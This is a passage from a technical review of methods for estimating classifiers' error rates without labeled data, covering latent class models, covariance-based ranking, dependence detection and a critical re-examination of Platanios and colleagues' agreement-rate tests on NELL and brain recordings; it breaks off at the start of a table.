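Modeling the wrong kind of dependence between tests can produce worse results than ignoring dependence. In simulations by Cerullo and colleagues, a model with one hidden trait sometimes performed worse than the independence model when the true correlations varied widely between pairs of tests. They recommend a model that estimates each correlation separately.

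Goodness-of-fit tests, which compare the observed frequencies of result patterns with those a model predicts, are a weak safeguard. In *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues examined how well such tests detect shared errors and reported problems. One difficulty is that the usual thresholds for goodness-of-fit tests are unreliable when many patterns are rare. Five diagnostic tests have 32 possible patterns, but only 17 occurred among the Ugandan children.

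Researchers can also use prior knowledge to make up for missing equations. *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests* (2001) notes that classical methods need at least four tests to estimate dependence, and it offers a Bayesian analysis for studies with fewer. The analysis uses prior probabilities for sensitivity and specificity, perhaps from earlier studies. But where the data cannot distinguish two solutions, the choice between them depends entirely on the prior, and a larger sample does not reduce its influence. For NELL's classifiers, Platanios and colleagues later chose the solution with the least dependence. In the tuberculosis example, that rule would select Hui and Walter's solution even if the tests really did miss the same patients.

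True labels for part of the sample address the problem directly. According to NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, Albert and Dodd found in follow-up work that even a small percentage of gold-standard results made the estimated error rates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. In the skin-test example, results from 50 people known to be infected could help distinguish the two solutions, because Mantoux would miss about two of them if errors were independent and six or seven under the shared-miss solution. Data from the unlabeled people would still make the other estimates more precise.

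Koukounari and colleagues tested partial labeling in simulations of five schistosomiasis tests, with 250 or 1,000 people and a prevalence of 8% or 40%. When half of the people had true labels, specificity estimates had little bias whichever model they fitted. Labeling 20% also helped a great deal, although estimates of sensitivity could still be off by as much as 10 percentage points in small samples. (This figure comes from simulations with the random-effects model, so the coding error may affect it.)

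Random labeling finds few infected people when prevalence is low. At 8% prevalence, a sample of 250 people contains about 20 who are infected, and labeling a random fifth of the sample would confirm only about four of them. Finding 50 would require more than 600 labels.

Medical researchers have tried labeling only the people on whom two tests disagree, which requires fewer labels. The systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* notes that experts generally advise against this method, called discrepancy analysis, because its estimates are biased. When two tests make the same mistake they agree, so the method never checks these shared errors, which cause the most trouble.

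### Applying the method to a stream of data

In *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, Slote and Lee (2024) replaced the two medical tests with two classifiers. They trained the classifiers on different columns of the data, hoping to make the classifiers' errors independent, and tried the method on two public datasets. The first contains measurements of 569 breast tumors, to be classified as malignant or benign. The second contains 32,561 records from the 1994 US census, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

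The method also needs two populations. Slote and Lee divided the census records by sex. The tumors had no obvious division, so a clustering algorithm split them into two groups. The two groups can differ in prevalence, but each classifier must have the same error rates in both.

| Data | Classifier | False-positive rate: estimate (true) | False-negative rate: estimate (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumors | Random forest | 4% (3%) | 31% (21%) |
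| Tumors | Support vector machine | 10% (13%) | 45% (45%) |
| Census | Logistic regression | 0.8% (5.8%) | 39% (55%) |
| Census | Random forest | 1.0% (9.4%) | 21% (48%) |

The error estimates are fairly good for the tumor data but much too low for the census data. Combining the census estimates with the estimated prevalences gives overall error rates of about 10% for logistic regression and 6% for the random forest, while the true rates are about 18% and 19%. The method therefore also ranks the two classifiers in the wrong order. Errors that the classifiers share would produce this kind of underestimate, and error rates that differ between men and women may have contributed.

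In Slote and Lee's tables, the true values of all four census error rates and of both tumor groups' prevalences lie outside the estimated intervals, although they write that the true values fell inside for both datasets. They also suggest a goodness-of-fit test for conditional independence, but with two classifiers and two populations the model leaves no degrees of freedom for one.

For streaming data, Slote and Lee trained two classifiers once and then gave them the tumor records one at a time. After each record, the program updated its running counts, divided all the records so far into two groups again, and recalculated the error rates with Hui and Walter's formula. Slote and Lee left out the first 250 steps because the results were unstable. Over the remaining steps, the average estimate of balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.96 for the random forest and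 0.73 for the support vector machine. Balanced accuracy calculated from the error rates they measured with labels was 0.84 and 0.88, respectively.

Because these classifiers did not change, the experiment does not show whether the method can track a learner that changes. The running counts would make its estimates slow to adjust. If a classifier errs on 10% of its first 10,000 inputs and on 20% of the next 1,000, its pooled error rate rises only from 10% to 10.9%. Fitting successive batches separately, which Dawid and Skene's model would also require, avoids this lag but increases sampling error. A self-training learner could then change between batches without violating the assumptions, as long as its error rates stayed the same within each batch and across the two populations.

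Equal error rates across populations are harder to guarantee. A learner may find most of its pseudo-labels for the positive class in the population where that class is common, and so improve more there. Hanada and Futami form their two populations by splitting inputs at a threshold on a predictor's score. This is convenient, but it requires annotators to err equally often on high-scoring and low-scoring inputs with the same true label. Using an older and a newer batch as the two populations would be even worse for detecting drift, because the method would assume that error rates had not changed over time.

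Some drift would not show up in the estimated error rates even if developers chose the populations well. Suppose both classifiers gradually learn to treat a tenth of the positives in each population as negatives. The frequencies of their outputs would be the same as if prevalence had fallen by a tenth. Hui and Walter's formula would therefore give unchanged error rates and lower prevalences. Developers who know that the true prevalence is stable could treat the lower estimates as a warning. Slote and Lee compare estimated prevalence with its value in training, but they interpret a difference as a change in the data.

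## Accuracy from the covariance of classifiers' predictions

Hui and Walter added a second population because two tests in one population give too few equations. Adding classifiers also gives more equations, and the covariances between their outputs then follow a simple pattern. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) showed how to use this pattern to rank conditionally independent classifiers without labels.

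The ranking uses balanced accuracy, which is the mean of sensitivity and specificity. A classifier that guesses at random or gives every input the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, no matter how rare one of the classes is.

### Why the covariances follow a pattern

Code "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, both for the output $f_i$ of classifier $i$ and for the true label $Y$. Let the class imbalance $b$ be the share of positive inputs minus the share of negative ones, which is also the average of $Y$. A classifier with sensitivity $\psi_i$ and specificity $\eta_i$ has an average output of $2\psi_i - 1$ on positives and $1 - 2\eta_i$ on negatives. The difference is $2(\psi_i + \eta_i - 1)$, or $2(2\pi_i - 1)$ if $\pi_i$ is the balanced accuracy. Since $Y$ also differs by 2 between the classes, the average output in each class departs from the overall average $\mu_i$ by

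$$E[f_i \mid Y] - \mu_i = (2\pi_i - 1)(Y - b).$$

Under conditional independence, two classifiers' outputs vary separately within each class, so only the true label can make them vary together. Their covariance is therefore

$$q_{ij} = (2\pi_i - 1)(2\pi_j - 1)\,E[(Y-b)^2] = (1 - b^2)(2\pi_i - 1)(2\pi_j - 1).$$

This is the covariance from Hui and Walter's method, apart from a factor of 4 that comes from the coding. The agreement measure $2a_{ij} - 1$ is the average product of two outputs, and the covariance subtracts the product of their averages from it. This subtraction removes the distortion that made the agreement formula underestimate error rates when only 10% of noun phrases were cities.

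If we set $v_i = \sqrt{1-b^2}\,(2\pi_i - 1)$, each covariance is a product, $q_{ij} = v_i v_j$. A matrix whose entries all have this form has rank one, meaning its rows are multiples of each other. Here are four conditionally independent classifiers on data in which 20% of noun phrases are cities, so $b = -0.6$.

| Classifier | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Overall accuracy | $v$ |
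|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.16 |

The covariances are 0.307 for A and B, 0.205 for A and C, 0.102 for A and D, 0.154 for B and C, 0.077 for B and D, and 0.051 for C and D. A's covariances with C and D are each four thirds of B's, which matches the ratio of their values of $v$, 0.64 and 0.48. The three-classifier solution, with covariances in place of agreement measures, recovers the values of $v$ for any three classifiers from their covariances.

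### Ranking the classifiers

With dozens of classifiers there are thousands of such triples, and they give slightly different estimates because of sampling error. Parisi and colleagues combine all the covariances by computing the matrix's leading eigenvector. This gives each classifier a weight, chosen so that the products of the weights best reproduce the matrix. When the matrix has rank one, the weights are proportional to the $v_i$, so sorting the classifiers by weight ranks them by balanced accuracy.

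The diagonal of the matrix needs correcting first. It holds each classifier's variance, $1 - \mu_i^2$, which depends on how evenly the classifier divides its answers between yes and no. If we leave these variances on the diagonal in the four-classifier example, the leading eigenvector ranks the classifiers B, A, D, C. Parisi and colleagues replace them with values inferred from the off-diagonal entries. They take logarithms of $|q_{ij}| = |v_i||v_j|$ to turn the product into a sum, estimate each $|v_i|$ by least squares, and put its square on the diagonal. The correction matters less in a large ensemble of accurate classifiers, where the off-diagonal entries dominate.

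The flip symmetry applies here too, and the usual solution is to assume that most of the classifiers do better than chance. Even a correct ranking can differ from the order of error rates. In the example, B ranks above C although B errs on 26% of inputs and C on only 15%. C has the lower error rate because it rarely predicts positive and most inputs are negative.

The eigenvector's entries can also be used as weights in a vote, which Parisi and colleagues call the spectral meta-learner. It outputs the sign of $\sum_i v_i f_i$, so A's vote counts four times as much as D's. When all the classifiers have accuracy close to chance, this vote approximates the maximum-likelihood vote.

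In simulations with 100 conditionally independent classifiers and 600 inputs, the best classifier had the largest weight in at least 80% of runs and one of the five largest in more than 99%. Parisi and colleagues then trained 33 standard learning algorithms on each of 17 real datasets. The classifier with the largest weight had a median true rank of first or second on ten datasets and third on three more. The worst result was eighth, on a task of distinguishing male from female abalone. Starting EM from the meta-learner also avoided poor solutions that EM reached from a majority vote on two stock-market datasets and one of place names, whereas the choice of start had made little difference in Zhang and colleagues' crowdsourcing experiments.

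Physicists have recently applied these methods to particle collisions. Alves, Almeida and Pimentel (2026) found in *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* that combined classifiers usually did somewhat worse than the best single one but performed more consistently across different kinds of signal.

### From a ranking to accuracies

The covariances determine only $v_i$, which depends on both balanced accuracy and class imbalance. In the example, balanced accuracies of 0.85, 0.76, 0.67 and 0.59 would produce the same averages and covariances if cities made up 30% of the inputs instead of 20%. The classifiers would rank in the same order, but A's average error over the two classes would be 15% instead of 10%. The four averages and four values of $v$ give only eight numbers, while the eight error rates and the class imbalance make nine unknowns.

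Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, showed that $b$ is the only missing piece. Once we know it, perhaps from a disease's prevalence in the population, sensitivity and specificity follow:

$$\psi_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \mu_i + v_i\sqrt{\tfrac{1-b}{1+b}}\right), \qquad \eta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \mu_i + v_i\sqrt{\tfrac{1+b}{1-b}}\right).$$

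They give two ways to estimate $b$ when nobody knows it. One uses the average product of three classifiers' deviations from their means, a third-order counterpart of the covariance. If the classifiers are conditionally independent in threes as well as in pairs, this average is

$$T_{ijk} = E[(Y-b)^3]\prod_{l \in \{i,j,k\}} (2\pi_l - 1), \qquad E[(Y-b)^3] = -2b(1-b^2).$$

Dividing $T$ by $v_i v_j v_k$ cancels the balanced accuracies and leaves $\alpha = -2b/\sqrt{1-b^2}$, so $b = -\alpha/\sqrt{4+\alpha^2}$. For A, B and C, $T$ is 0.147 and the product of the $v$ values is 0.098, so $\alpha$ is 1.5. Then $b$ is −1.5/2.5 = −0.6, which means cities make up 20% of the inputs. If they made up 30%, $\alpha$ would be about 0.87.

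The other way is to try many values of $b$ and keep the one with the highest likelihood. Each value implies a sensitivity and specificity for every classifier, which we can use to calculate the likelihood of all the observed outputs under Dawid and Skene's model. This search has only one dimension, however many classifiers there are, but its guarantee requires all of them to be jointly conditionally independent.

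In simulations with ten classifiers, the error of both estimates shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ inputs, and the likelihood search was more accurate. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger also trained ten classifiers to pick out gamma rays among 19,000 telescope records, giving each its own 200 labeled examples. They repeated this 30 times with new training sets. Weighting the votes by the estimated sensitivities and specificities beat the spectral meta-learner in every run, by about 2% on average. The real-data results measure the accuracy of the combined vote, not how close the estimates for individual classifiers were to the truth.

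With more than two classes, the method can compare each class with all the rest. This yields the class frequencies and the diagonals of the confusion matrices, but not how often a classifier makes each kind of mistake. Suppose cities, rivers and mountains are equally common. A classifier that tends to mistake cities for rivers, rivers for mountains and mountains for cities can produce the same averages and covariances in every two-way split as one that makes the reverse mistakes. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger proved that, in general, no combination of such splits determines the full confusion matrices, so methods that estimate them, including Zhang and colleagues', use third-order statistics.

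### Finding classifiers that share errors

Shared errors can break the rank-one pattern. Parisi and colleagues analyze a "cartel", a group of classifiers that predict a target other than the true labels. The off-diagonal covariances then form a rank-two matrix. If the cartel's target is unrelated to the true labels, one eigenvector describes the cartel and the other describes the classifiers outside it.

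The leading eigenvector belongs to whichever group has the larger eigenvalue. In a simulation with 67 honest classifiers and 33 cartel members, the ranking still worked, but the margin was small. The simulation's settings imply expected eigenvalues of about 6.2 for the honest group and 5.3 for the cartel. A cartel of 37 would have had the larger eigenvalue, and the ranking would then have measured agreement with the cartel's target.

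*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) extends the model to several groups of classifiers. Each group has a hidden source of information, and its members are independent given that source's answer. The sources are independent given the true label. Each classifier then has two numbers, one for pairings within its group and one for pairings outside it, and the covariance of two classifiers is the product of their corresponding numbers.

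Comparing four classifiers at a time reveals the groups. Under independence, $q_{AB}\,q_{CD}$, $q_{AC}\,q_{BD}$ and $q_{AD}\,q_{BC}$ all equal $v_A v_B v_C v_D$, which is 0.0157 in the example. If A and B share errors and their covariance rises from 0.307 to 0.40, the first product becomes 0.0205 and the other two do not change. This mismatch alone could come from either A and B or C and D. More classifiers make it possible to tell which, because A and B will also produce mismatches alongside other pairs. Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues therefore give each pair a score that adds up its mismatches over all choices of the other two classifiers. A clustering algorithm puts classifiers with high pairwise scores in the same group, and the method keeps the number of groups that best fits the covariances.

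They tested this on data from a contest to detect cancer mutations, for which laboratories had submitted about a hundred classifiers. The table gives balanced errors, which are 100% minus balanced accuracy.

| Dataset | Average classifier | Majority vote | Model with independent errors | Model with dependent groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 6.1% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| S2 | 8.7% | 4.0% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
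| S3 | 8.3% | 4.3% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Giving the independent model the classifiers' true accuracies did not change its errors, so the improvement probably came from counting dependent classifiers as fewer separate votes, not from better accuracy estimates. The estimates could be checked in simulations. Those that assumed independence worsened quickly as a dependent group grew, while the new method's estimates stayed almost perfect until the group had six of the 20 classifiers. When the group had more than seven, the new method failed completely to recover the groups.

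Classifiers' dependencies may also not fall into separate groups. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) argues that language models used as judges have dense, overlapping dependencies because they share training data, architectures and prompts. *CARE* (2026) allows direct links between individual judges. It separates these links from the influence of hidden factors, then uses the links to divide the judges into three conditionally independent groups.

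### Dependence that leaves no trace

These checks detect differences between pairs, so they cannot detect a source of error that all the classifiers share. Suppose every classifier learned from the same imperfect teacher and is independent of the others given the teacher's answer. The model of Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues then has a single group, and the covariances have rank one. Third-order statistics and the full likelihood also fit perfectly, because the outputs follow Dawid and Skene's model with the teacher's answer in place of the true label.

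The method will then estimate how well each classifier reproduces the teacher. Write $\pi_T$ for the teacher's balanced accuracy and $\pi_i^T$ for classifier $i$'s balanced accuracy when we score it against the teacher. Its real balanced accuracy satisfies

$$2\pi_i - 1 = (2\pi_T - 1)(2\pi_i^T - 1).$$

If the four classifiers in the example had a teacher with a balanced accuracy of 0.8, the method would still give estimates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, but the true values would be 0.74, 0.68, 0.62 and 0.56. The ranking is still correct as long as the teacher does better than chance, but every estimate is too high, and adding more classifiers with the same teacher does not correct this.

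Self-training can create a teacher of this kind. If several components use the same features and retrain on the same pseudo-labels, they may all learn the same mistakes. The pseudo-labels could then get worse while the components match them as closely as before, and the estimates would show no drift.

Real data can also look more independent than it is. Parisi and colleagues report that many of their classifiers made identical errors on songs from Last.fm. Yet the leading eigenvalue made up 78% of the total there, compared with 70% for survey data that they considered approximately independent. Their numerical measure of dependence was about the same for both datasets, so the comparison is only suggestive. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) concludes that without conditional independence, models' answers can generally give only a range of possible values.

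### Estimating a model's error on shifted data

Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, place the assumption on the inputs. They want to estimate a model's risk, meaning its average loss, on data that may look nothing like its training data. Each input must consist of three views that are conditionally independent given the true label. The loss must also split into a part that needs no label and one score from each view:

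$$L(x, y) = A(x) - \sum_{v=1}^{3} f_v(x_v, y).$$

This holds, for example, if each of three neural networks takes one view as input, the model adds their scores for each class and converts the sums to probabilities, and the loss is the negative log probability of the true class.

Let $(M_v)_{ij}$ be the average score that view $v$ gives to class $i$ when the true class is $j$. These matrices play the role of confusion matrices, with numerical scores in place of discrete answers. If $\pi_j$ is now the frequency of class $j$, conditional independence gives

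$$E[f_1(x_1,i_1)\,f_2(x_2,i_2)\,f_3(x_3,i_3)] = \sum_j \pi_j (M_1)_{i_1 j}(M_2)_{i_2 j}(M_3)_{i_3 j},$$

with similar equations for single views and pairs. Unlabeled data supply the left-hand sides. Steinhardt and Liang solve for the matrices and frequencies with tensor decomposition, which splits a three-dimensional table of averages into one product per class. The risk is then

$$R = E[A(x)] - \sum_j \pi_j \sum_v (M_v)_{jj}.$$

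Label switching affects this solution too, so the method chooses the matching of recovered classes to labels that gives the lowest risk, which Steinhardt and Liang call the "optimistic risk". If the meanings of 0 and 1 were swapped after training, the model would be wrong almost every time, but the estimate would not change.

In practice, the number of inputs needed grows roughly with the cube of the number of classes, and it rises sharply if a class is rare or if two classes receive similar scores. It does not depend on the size of the model or of the inputs.

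Their experiments used images of handwritten digits. Each image interleaved pixels from three different pictures of the same digit, which made the three views conditionally independent, as the method assumes. They trained a model on 10,000 such images and then dimmed the test images by amounts that varied with distance from the center. With 10,000 unlabeled test images at each level of distortion, the method estimated the risk accurately. They also retrained the model to minimize its estimated risk. The retrained model did worse than the original when the distortion was small, but much better when it was large. These results show that the method tolerates severe changes in the data, but the experiments didn't test whether naturally occurring views are independent enough for the method to work.

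Views that are conditionally independent given the true label would protect a self-training learner from correlated errors. If each component uses only its own view, retraining them all on the same wrong pseudo-labels cannot make their errors on new inputs conditionally dependent. Subclasses break this independence. Universities, for example, have recognizable names and appear in recognizable contexts. If a component that uses only spelling and another that uses only the surrounding words both start to classify universities as cities, they will make the same mistakes.

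Steinhardt and Liang's method can handle subclasses if the views are independent within each subclass and the scores distinguish all the subclasses. They leave open whether the risk can be estimated from views that are partly dependent in other ways. They also leave open whether two independent views, which cannot determine the risk exactly, could give an upper bound on it.

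## The agreement-rate method tested on NELL in 2014

NELL's components used separate views, but its developers could not assume those views were independent. In the lecture slides *Never Ending Language Learning*, Mitchell (2014) describes the problem that a learning system can measure whether its parts are consistent with each other but not whether they are correct. By then NELL held more than 70 million candidate beliefs, far too many for people to check.

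Platanios and colleagues proposed keeping the agreement rates but dropping the assumption that errors are independent. Many sets of error rates then fit the same agreement rates, so their method picks the set in which errors depend on each other the least.

### More unknowns than equations

The method treats the rate at which several classifiers err together as a separate unknown. For a set $A$ of yes-or-no classifiers, let $a_A$ be the share of inputs on which they all give the same answer, and $e_A$ the share on which they all err. They agree when all of them are wrong or none is, so the identity for two classifiers extends to sets of any size:

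$$a_A = e_A + 1 + \sum_{\emptyset \neq I \subseteq A} (-1)^{|I|}\, e_I.$$

The 1 plus the sum is the probability that no classifier in the set errs. The sum subtracts the individual error rates, adds back the pairwise error rates because the first step subtracted them twice, and keeps alternating between subtraction and addition up to the whole set.

For $N$ classifiers, each subset of two or more gives one equation, for a total of $2^N - N - 1$. The unknowns are the error rates of all the non-empty subsets, and there are $2^N - 1$ of them. Four classifiers therefore give 11 equations in 15 unknowns, so the system has infinitely many solutions.

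The real shortage of equations is larger, because some of them repeat each other. Each three-way agreement rate follows from the three pairwise rates, so only seven of the 11 equations add information. Four classifiers can split over a yes-or-no question in eight ways. They can all agree, one can disagree with the other three (four ways), or they can divide two against two (three ways). The outputs show how often each split occurs, but not how often each side is right. Those eight unknown shares account for the gap between 15 unknowns and seven equations. With eight classifiers the gap is 128, although the count in the 2014 paper suggests it is only eight.

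*The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) criticizes Platanios and colleagues for treating the agreement equations as a linear system that can be understood by counting equations and unknowns. But the equations are linear as long as each joint error rate is a separate unknown, and counting works if repeated equations are left out. The equations become nonlinear when products of individual error rates replace the joint rates, as in the three-classifier solution. Corrada-Emmanuel separately objects that agreement rates discard information about which answer the classifiers gave.

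### Choosing the least dependent solution

If errors were independent, each joint error rate $e_A$ would equal the product of the individual rates. Platanios and colleagues look for the solution of the agreement equations that comes closest to this, by minimizing

$$c(e) = \sum_{|A| \ge 2} \Big( e_A - \prod_{i \in A} e_i \Big)^2.$$

The method adds two kinds of constraints. Each classifier's error rate must be below 0.5, which rules out the equivalent solution where every classifier's output is flipped. The rate $e_A$ at which all classifiers in a set $A$ err together also cannot exceed the rate for any smaller set inside it, so $e_A \le e_{A \setminus i}$ for every member $i$.

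These constraints don't exclude every impossible solution. Suppose classifier 1 errs on 10% of inputs, and classifiers 2 and 3 err on all of those inputs. All three then err together on 10% of inputs, but the constraints would also accept a three-way error rate of zero. A complete set of constraints would require every combination of right and wrong answers to have a probability of at least zero.

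The number of unknowns doubles with each added classifier, so Platanios and colleagues also offer a shortcut. It uses only the pairwise agreement rates and approximates the joint error rate of a larger set from those of smaller sets:

$$e_A = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{i \in A} e_{A \setminus i}\, e_i.$$

This may even improve the estimates, because large sets rarely err together and a finite sample measures such rare events poorly.

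For pairs, the objective has a simple meaning. Take $u_i = 1 - 2e_i$ and $b_{ij} = 2a_{ij} - 1$ from the three-classifier solution. Substituting the agreement equation gives

$$e_{ij} - e_i e_j = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(b_{ij} - u_i u_j).$$

The pairwise objective, shown on Platanios and colleagues' conference poster, sums the squares of the left-hand side. Minimizing it finds the values of $u_i$ whose products come as close as possible to the observed $b_{ij}$. Apart from the constraints, the shortcut is therefore the model of independent errors fitted by least squares. It allows errors to be dependent, but only as much as the independent model leaves unexplained.

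With three classifiers, the objective can usually reach zero, and both versions then return the same answer as the three-classifier formula. If two of the classifiers share errors, the new method's estimates are therefore wrong in the same way as the formula's. The new method and the formula differ when the formula gives an impossible result, or when adding a fourth classifier gives agreement rates that independent errors could not produce.

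### Whether the problem is convex

The method's optimization problem is not convex, although Platanios and colleagues suggest that the method did well partly because the problem is convex. In a convex problem, the objective at the midpoint between two candidate solutions is never higher than the average of its values at those solutions, so a solver cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the global one. The constraints here are convex, but the objective contains products of unknowns, and an example with two classifiers is enough to show that the objective is not convex.

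| | $e_1$ | $e_2$ | $e_{12}$ | Agreement rate | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Second solution | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Midpoint | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.00000625 |

All three rows satisfy the agreement equation and the constraints, yet the objective is higher at the midpoint than at either end. The problem is not convex, so a solver may stop at a solution that isn't the best.

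Later results are consistent with this. In an expanded 2015 report, Platanios and colleagues repeated the NELL test with a different solver and a looser constraint, requiring only most of the classifiers to beat chance. The average deviation rose from 0.0049 to 0.0066. With 11 classifiers of brain recordings, the full method had 2,047 unknowns and was off by 0.153 on average, while the pairwise shortcut was off by 0.051. The report says the full method "completely fails" there and attributes this to the solver. A 2016 paper by Platanios and colleagues gives no result for the full method on those recordings because the solver failed. The size of the problem and the repeated equations may also have contributed to the failures.

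The 2014 paper also tries two methods based on likelihood. The first finds the error rates that make the observed splits most probable. If the classifiers divide into groups $C_1$ and $C_2$, either all of $C_1$ and none of $C_2$ are wrong, or the reverse, and the method adds the two probabilities. Platanios and colleagues mention that this likelihood has many local optima. A more basic defect is that it depends on the error rates only through the frequencies of the splits. Every solution of the agreement equations therefore has the same likelihood, so the answer depends on where the solver stops.

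The second method adds a penalty equal to the dependence objective multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. Platanios and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10 to make the penalty about as large as the log-likelihood, and found that the results depended strongly on this choice. The penalty acts as a prior that favors independent errors.

### How the NELL test worked

The NELL test covered 15 categories: animal, beverage, bird, body part, city, disease, drug, fish, food, fruit, muscle, person, protein, river and vegetable. Each category had between 18,826 and 21,840 labeled noun phrases. Four classifiers judged whether a phrase belonged to the category. One used the phrase's spelling, and the other three used, respectively, the adjectives, the verbs, and the words and phrases that appeared with it on web pages. Because these three all relied on the surrounding text, a misleading context could affect all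 of them.

Platanios and colleagues estimated error rates from agreement rates, without using labels, and then used the labels on the same phrases to calculate the true error rates. The agreement equations hold exactly within any sample, so using the same phrases for both nearly removes sampling error from the comparison. The comparison tests whether the method picks the right solution, but provides little evidence of how well the estimates would apply to new phrases.

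The second test used brain recordings from eight people who read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel one word at a time. Eight classifiers each predicted which of two passages a person had been reading from 40 seconds of brain activity. Each classifier represented the text differently, for example by the number of letters in each word, by parts of speech or by the characters' emotions. The researchers repeated the test for 11 brain regions, with 924 labeled examples in each.

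The table gives the average difference between estimated and true individual error rates, so 0.01 is one percentage point.

| Method | NELL, all phrases | NELL, 50 phrases per category | Brain, 4 classifiers | Brain, 8 classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least dependence | 0.0049 | 0.0082 | 0.110 | 0.044 |
| Least dependence, pairs only | 0.0052 | – | – | 0.044 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.028 | 0.201 | 0.106 | 0.320 |
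| Likelihood with penalty | 0.015 | 0.131 | 0.096 | 0.280 |

The reported numbers must be averages, although the paper describes its measure as a sum of absolute differences. The NELL figure is 0.0029 for all 15 individual and joint error rates and 0.0049 for the four individual rates alone. A sum over all 15 could not be smaller than a sum over four of them.

### How good the NELL estimates were

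An average deviation of half a percentage point sounds very accurate. Platanios and colleagues compare it with 2.82 percentage points for the formula that assumes independent errors, and conclude that dropping this assumption made the estimates almost six times better.

However, the two methods differ in more than the assumption. The formula used only the three classifiers based on adjectives, verbs and surrounding phrases. It left out spelling, the view that differed most from the others, so it may have used the three classifiers that shared the most errors. The formula's average also includes some impossible estimates, which the new method's constraints rule out.

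The pairwise shortcut scored 0.0052, almost as well as the full method, even though it is a least-squares fit that assumes independent errors. So most of the improvement probably came from the fourth classifier and the constraints. A fairer test would have run the new method on the same three classifiers, or fitted a model with independent errors to all four.

A given deviation is also more serious when the error rate is low, as it was in many categories. If a classifier errs on 3% of phrases, an estimate that is off by half a percentage point is off by a sixth of the true rate. Platanios and colleagues chart the results for five categories, on scales that stop at 10% for beverages, birds and proteins, 20% for body parts and 30% for people.

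When error rates are this low, a crude guess can come close. Suppose two classifiers each err on 2.5% of phrases and err together on 0.5%. They then disagree on 4%. Splitting that evenly gives an estimated error rate of 2% each, half a percentage point too low. The 2014 paper does not compare its estimates with a simple baseline like this, so it is hard to tell how much of their accuracy comes from the method and how much from the low error rates.

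Platanios and colleagues also report that the method ranked the four classifiers correctly in all 15 categories. This is useful evidence because low error rates alone would not produce a correct ranking. In a 2017 paper, though, Platanios and colleagues reported worse scores for the method on the same task, including some ranking mistakes.

It is also unclear where the labels came from. The paper thanks Alan Ritter and Siddharth Varia for the NELL data but does not explain who or what decided the correct answers. The 2016 paper only calls the true labels known. Assigning all 308,130 labels by hand, at ten seconds each, would take more than 850 hours. People may have done this work, or a program may have taken some labels from an existing database. If the labels came from NELL's own beliefs, the "true" error rates would measure disagreement with NELL, and any mistake the classifiers shared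 with those beliefs would count as correct.

### More classifiers in the brain test

The brain test avoids that uncertainty because the researchers knew which passage each person had read. It was also harder. The charts of three regions use a scale from 0 to 0.5, where 0.5 is chance performance.

The agreement-rate method's estimates were off by 0.11 on average with four classifiers and by 0.044 with eight. With four, the method may have been little better than guessing 0.25 for every classifier, which would be off by 0.125 on average if the true error rates were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. Maximum likelihood did worse with eight classifiers than with four. Its average deviation was 0.32, while a constant guess of 0.25 can be off by at most 0.25 when all true rates lie between 0 and 0.5.

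Platanios and colleagues conclude that more classifiers give better estimates. This is plausible because eight classifiers form 28 pairs, and the pairwise fit estimates only eight error rates from them. If two of the eight share errors, the other 27 pairs limit how much that can distort the estimates. But the evidence is weak. The researchers picked only one set of four classifiers at random, and the four they left out may have been easier to assess. In the 2015 rerun with 11 classifiers, the pairwise shortcut was off by 0.051, slightly more than with eight, although the solver had also changed.

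Adding more classifiers helps much less if they all share a source of error. All of these classifiers use the same brain recording, so if the person moved or stopped paying attention, they would all have worse data.

### The dependence score and rare categories

Platanios and colleagues used the labels to check how far NELL's classifiers were from making independent errors. For each pair they calculated

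$$\left| \frac{e_{ij}}{e_i e_j} - 1 \right|$$

and averaged it over all pairs and categories. Independent errors would give zero, and NELL's classifiers scored 8.18. If joint errors were more common than expected in every pair, this means that they occurred about nine times as often as independence predicts.

That is surprising for a system designed to have components with uncorrelated errors. The paper uses the score to explain why the independence formula did badly, but does not explain the score itself. Rare categories may be one reason. Conditionally independent classifiers often err together when they tend to miss a rare class, as in the earlier example with cities. Suppose 10% of the phrases belong to the category, and two such classifiers each miss half of them but make no other mistakes. Each errs on 5% of all phrases, and they err together on 2.5%. That is ten times the 0.25% that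 independent errors would give, so the score is 9.

The score depends on a ratio, so it can be very high even when the classifiers make few errors. In this example, the ratio equals 1 divided by the share of positives, regardless of how many positives the classifiers miss. With 1% positives, the score would be 99.

With three classifiers like these, each pair agrees on 95% of phrases, and the independence formula gives an error rate of $(1 - \sqrt{0.9})/2$, or about 2.6%, instead of the true 5%. Adding a fourth classifier of the same kind leaves the pairwise shortcut's estimate at 2.6%, because all six agreement rates still fit independent errors perfectly. The full method also uses the four-way agreement rate, which raises its estimate to 3.1%. The next table shows what the full method gets wrong.

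| Split | Share of phrases | What is true | Least dependent solution |
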